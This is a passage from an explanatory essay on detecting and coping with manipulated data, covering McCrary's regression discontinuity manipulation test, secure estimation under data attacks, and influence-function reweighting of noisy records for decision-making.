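They also considered innocent explanations. The formula itself does not produce the drop, since there is no jump at 47 across its roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers. Colombia's 1999 recession could have made more people poor, but the drop had already appeared in 1998, and household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003 show no such drop when scored with the same formula. Officials might also have become better at finding poor households, or might have interviewed poorer areas later. But the mix of areas hardly changed, and a poorer mix would move the whole distribution down without causing a sudden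 drop at exactly 47.

The evidence about motive is weaker. In the six months before a mayoral election, the drop was larger where the previous election had been closer. A one-standard-deviation increase in competitiveness went with a drop about 0.18 standard deviations larger. Camacho and Conover found no significant relationship in two comparison periods further from the election, as one would expect if politicians lowered scores to win votes. But the main estimate uses only 132 observations, and the estimate for the same months a year earlier, 0.07, is close enough to 0.18 that the difference could be due to chance.

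### Testing for a jump

*Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary, 2007) provides a formal test for jumps like this one. Researchers often measure the effect of a programme by comparing people just above and just below a cutoff, but the comparison can mislead if people have chosen which side to be on.

1. Count the people in narrow bands of the score, with no band crossing the cutoff.
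2. Fit a line to the heights of the bands on each side separately, giving the most weight to the bands nearest the cutoff.
3. Extend both lines to the cutoff and subtract the logarithm of the height on the left from the logarithm of the height on the right.
4. Compare the difference with its standard error.

If 5% of people per point are just below the cutoff and 3.5% just above it, the difference in logs is ln 3.5 − ln 5, or about −0.36, a drop of 30%. Using the test, McCrary found no jump at 50% in elections to the US House of Representatives, where candidates can't control their vote share precisely, but strong evidence of one in House votes on bills, where members can coordinate and see how their colleagues voted.

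The test can miss manipulation that moves people in both directions. McCrary imagines teachers marking an exam that decides who attends summer school. They fail some students who would benefit from summer school and pass an equal number who would be harmed by it, so there is no jump, but summer school appears more effective than it is. If teachers instead give extra points to randomly chosen students who have just failed, there is a jump, but comparing the two sides of the cutoff can still give the right answer. The test also doesn't detect changes far from the cutoff, so the 45,000 Colombians with a score of 31 don't add to the drop at 47.

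People may have manipulated the scores even if the test result is insignificant. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, ran 45 tests with data from 36 publications. In over 44% of them, the data could not rule out an upward jump of 50% at the cutoff. He recommends *equivalence testing*, which starts by assuming the jump is large and drops that assumption only if the data show it is below a chosen limit.

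### When the manipulator is consistent

Camacho and Conover could compare the suspicious scores with scores from before officials knew the formula, and with surveys that did not decide who received benefits. A defender may have no such comparison. In the game with one guard and two targets, an attacker who always pretends to gain 1 at A produces the same evidence as an honest attacker who does gain 1 there. If the defender first thinks there is a 20% chance that he is pretending, Bayes' rule keeps her estimate at 20% even after a thousand attacks. She needs evidence that he can't influence, such as the price his buyer pays.

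Changing the stakes will not expose him if he keeps up the pretence, unlike the phone users in Kenya, who responded openly to rewards.

### Deciding and estimating together

Tests often leave some doubt about whether the data are false, but the decision maker still needs an estimate. A common procedure is to test first and then estimate as if the test's conclusion were certain. Suppose the florist sees a 60% chance that the hotel's records are genuine, in which case the contract would cost her $28 a day on average, and a 40% chance that a rival planted the 100s, in which case it would cost her $10. The hotel offers her $25 a day. If she treats the records as certainly genuine, she refuses. But her expected cost is 0.6 × 28 + 0.4 × 10, or $20.80 a day, so she gives up an expected profit of $4.20 a day by refusing.

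If she also has to decide whether to accuse the rival, an average is not enough. Sihag and Tajer (2018), in *Secure Estimation under Causative Attacks*, show how to choose a verdict and an estimate together. In their model, an attacker has corrupted the historical data or misled the expert that a statistician relies on for her model. Her new observations may be accurate, but she could be interpreting them with the wrong model. She has a list of the models that could be true and a prior probability for each. She tries to minimise the ratio

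q = (highest average estimation error for any verdict) / (average error if attacks were impossible),

while missing or misidentifying at most a share β of attacks. She can also limit the share of false alarms.

For each verdict, the best estimate is the usual Bayesian one under the corresponding model. The best verdict depends on both how well each model fits the data and how accurate the resulting estimate would be. A test designed only to detect attacks doesn't account for the estimate's accuracy, so testing first and estimating afterwards generally gives a higher q.

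q rises as the limit on missed attacks gets stricter. In a simulation with two sensors, q was 1.05 when the rule could miss or misidentify about 65% of attacks and 1.15 when the limit was 42%, although the false-alarm rates also differed. A simpler method that detects an attack, identifies the affected sensor and then estimates had ratios of 1.46 and 1.49. Sihag and Tajer designed it for large networks, where the best rule takes too long to compute. With ten sensors, any of which the attacker might have compromised, there are 1,023 possible attacks.

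The formula for q averages the error for each verdict over only the cases in which that verdict is correct. Wrong verdicts count only towards the limits on missed attacks and false alarms, so a low q with a high β doesn't mean that she would estimate better by ignoring attacks. The method also requires her to know what each possible attack would do to the model, so an attacker can defeat it with an attack she hasn't modelled.

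### Finding the records that change a decision

A decision maker can sometimes improve her decision without knowing why a record is wrong, as long as she can tell which records affect it. Suppose a firm must send its goods by road A, which really costs $5 per tonne, or road B, which really costs $6. It predicts each cost by averaging four records.

| Record | Cost of A | Cost of B | Effect on A's lead of giving the record more weight |
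|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | +0.875 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | +0.875 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | +0.875 |
| 4 | 7 | 4.5 | −2.625 |

The averages are $6.50 for A and about $6.63 for B, so the firm correctly chooses A. Record 3 has the largest errors, but both costs are too high by $4, so the difference between them is right. If the firm discards this record as an outlier, the averages become $5.67 and $5.50, and it switches to B. If it discards record 4 instead, A's average is $1 lower than B's.

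The last column is a simple *influence function*, which estimates how a result would change if one record counted slightly more. *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (Zhang, Amin and Perakis, 2026) extends this idea to linear programs, where the costs and constraints are linear in the decision. The *reduced cost* is the predicted cost of moving one unit from the chosen solution towards a neighbouring one. If it is close to zero, a small error can change the decision.

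Their method needs a large set of possibly noisy records and a small set of accurate ones. For each accurate case, it checks whether the current model leads to the right decision, then gives higher scores to records that strengthen a right decision or weaken a wrong one. The method averages these scores over the accurate cases, gives each record a weight proportional to exp(0.05 × score), and refits the model. The main version repeats this five times.

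For a linear model fitted by least squares, a record's effect on the reduced cost is how far its residual points in the direction that separates the two solutions, multiplied by how closely its features match those of the accurate case. If either factor is zero, the record does not affect the choice between the solutions, however wrong it is.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on finding the cheapest route through a small grid, using 400 training records, a fifth of them corrupted, and 100 accurate records. Average regret was 1.003 with equal weights, 0.944 with the method's weights and 0.851 when all the data were clean, so the method removed 39% of the regret that corruption added. A competing method that measured each record's influence on a different decision-based loss removed about 30%, so most of the gain came from judging records by their effect on decisions. On random linear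 programs, the new method removed only about 15%.

The method also helped when the model had the wrong form. With a linear model and strongly curved true costs, it recovered about half of the loss due to corruption. But with a neural network, the repeated version did slightly worse than equal weights, probably because errors in the influence estimates accumulate over the rounds. A simpler version without repetition did best with the neural network.

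With very few accurate cases, equal weights gave better decisions, and with many, the firm would do better to fit the model to those cases alone. The experiments added random errors to randomly chosen records. The firm can't tell from the scores whether an error was deliberate. An opponent who could also alter the accurate cases could make the method favour his false records.
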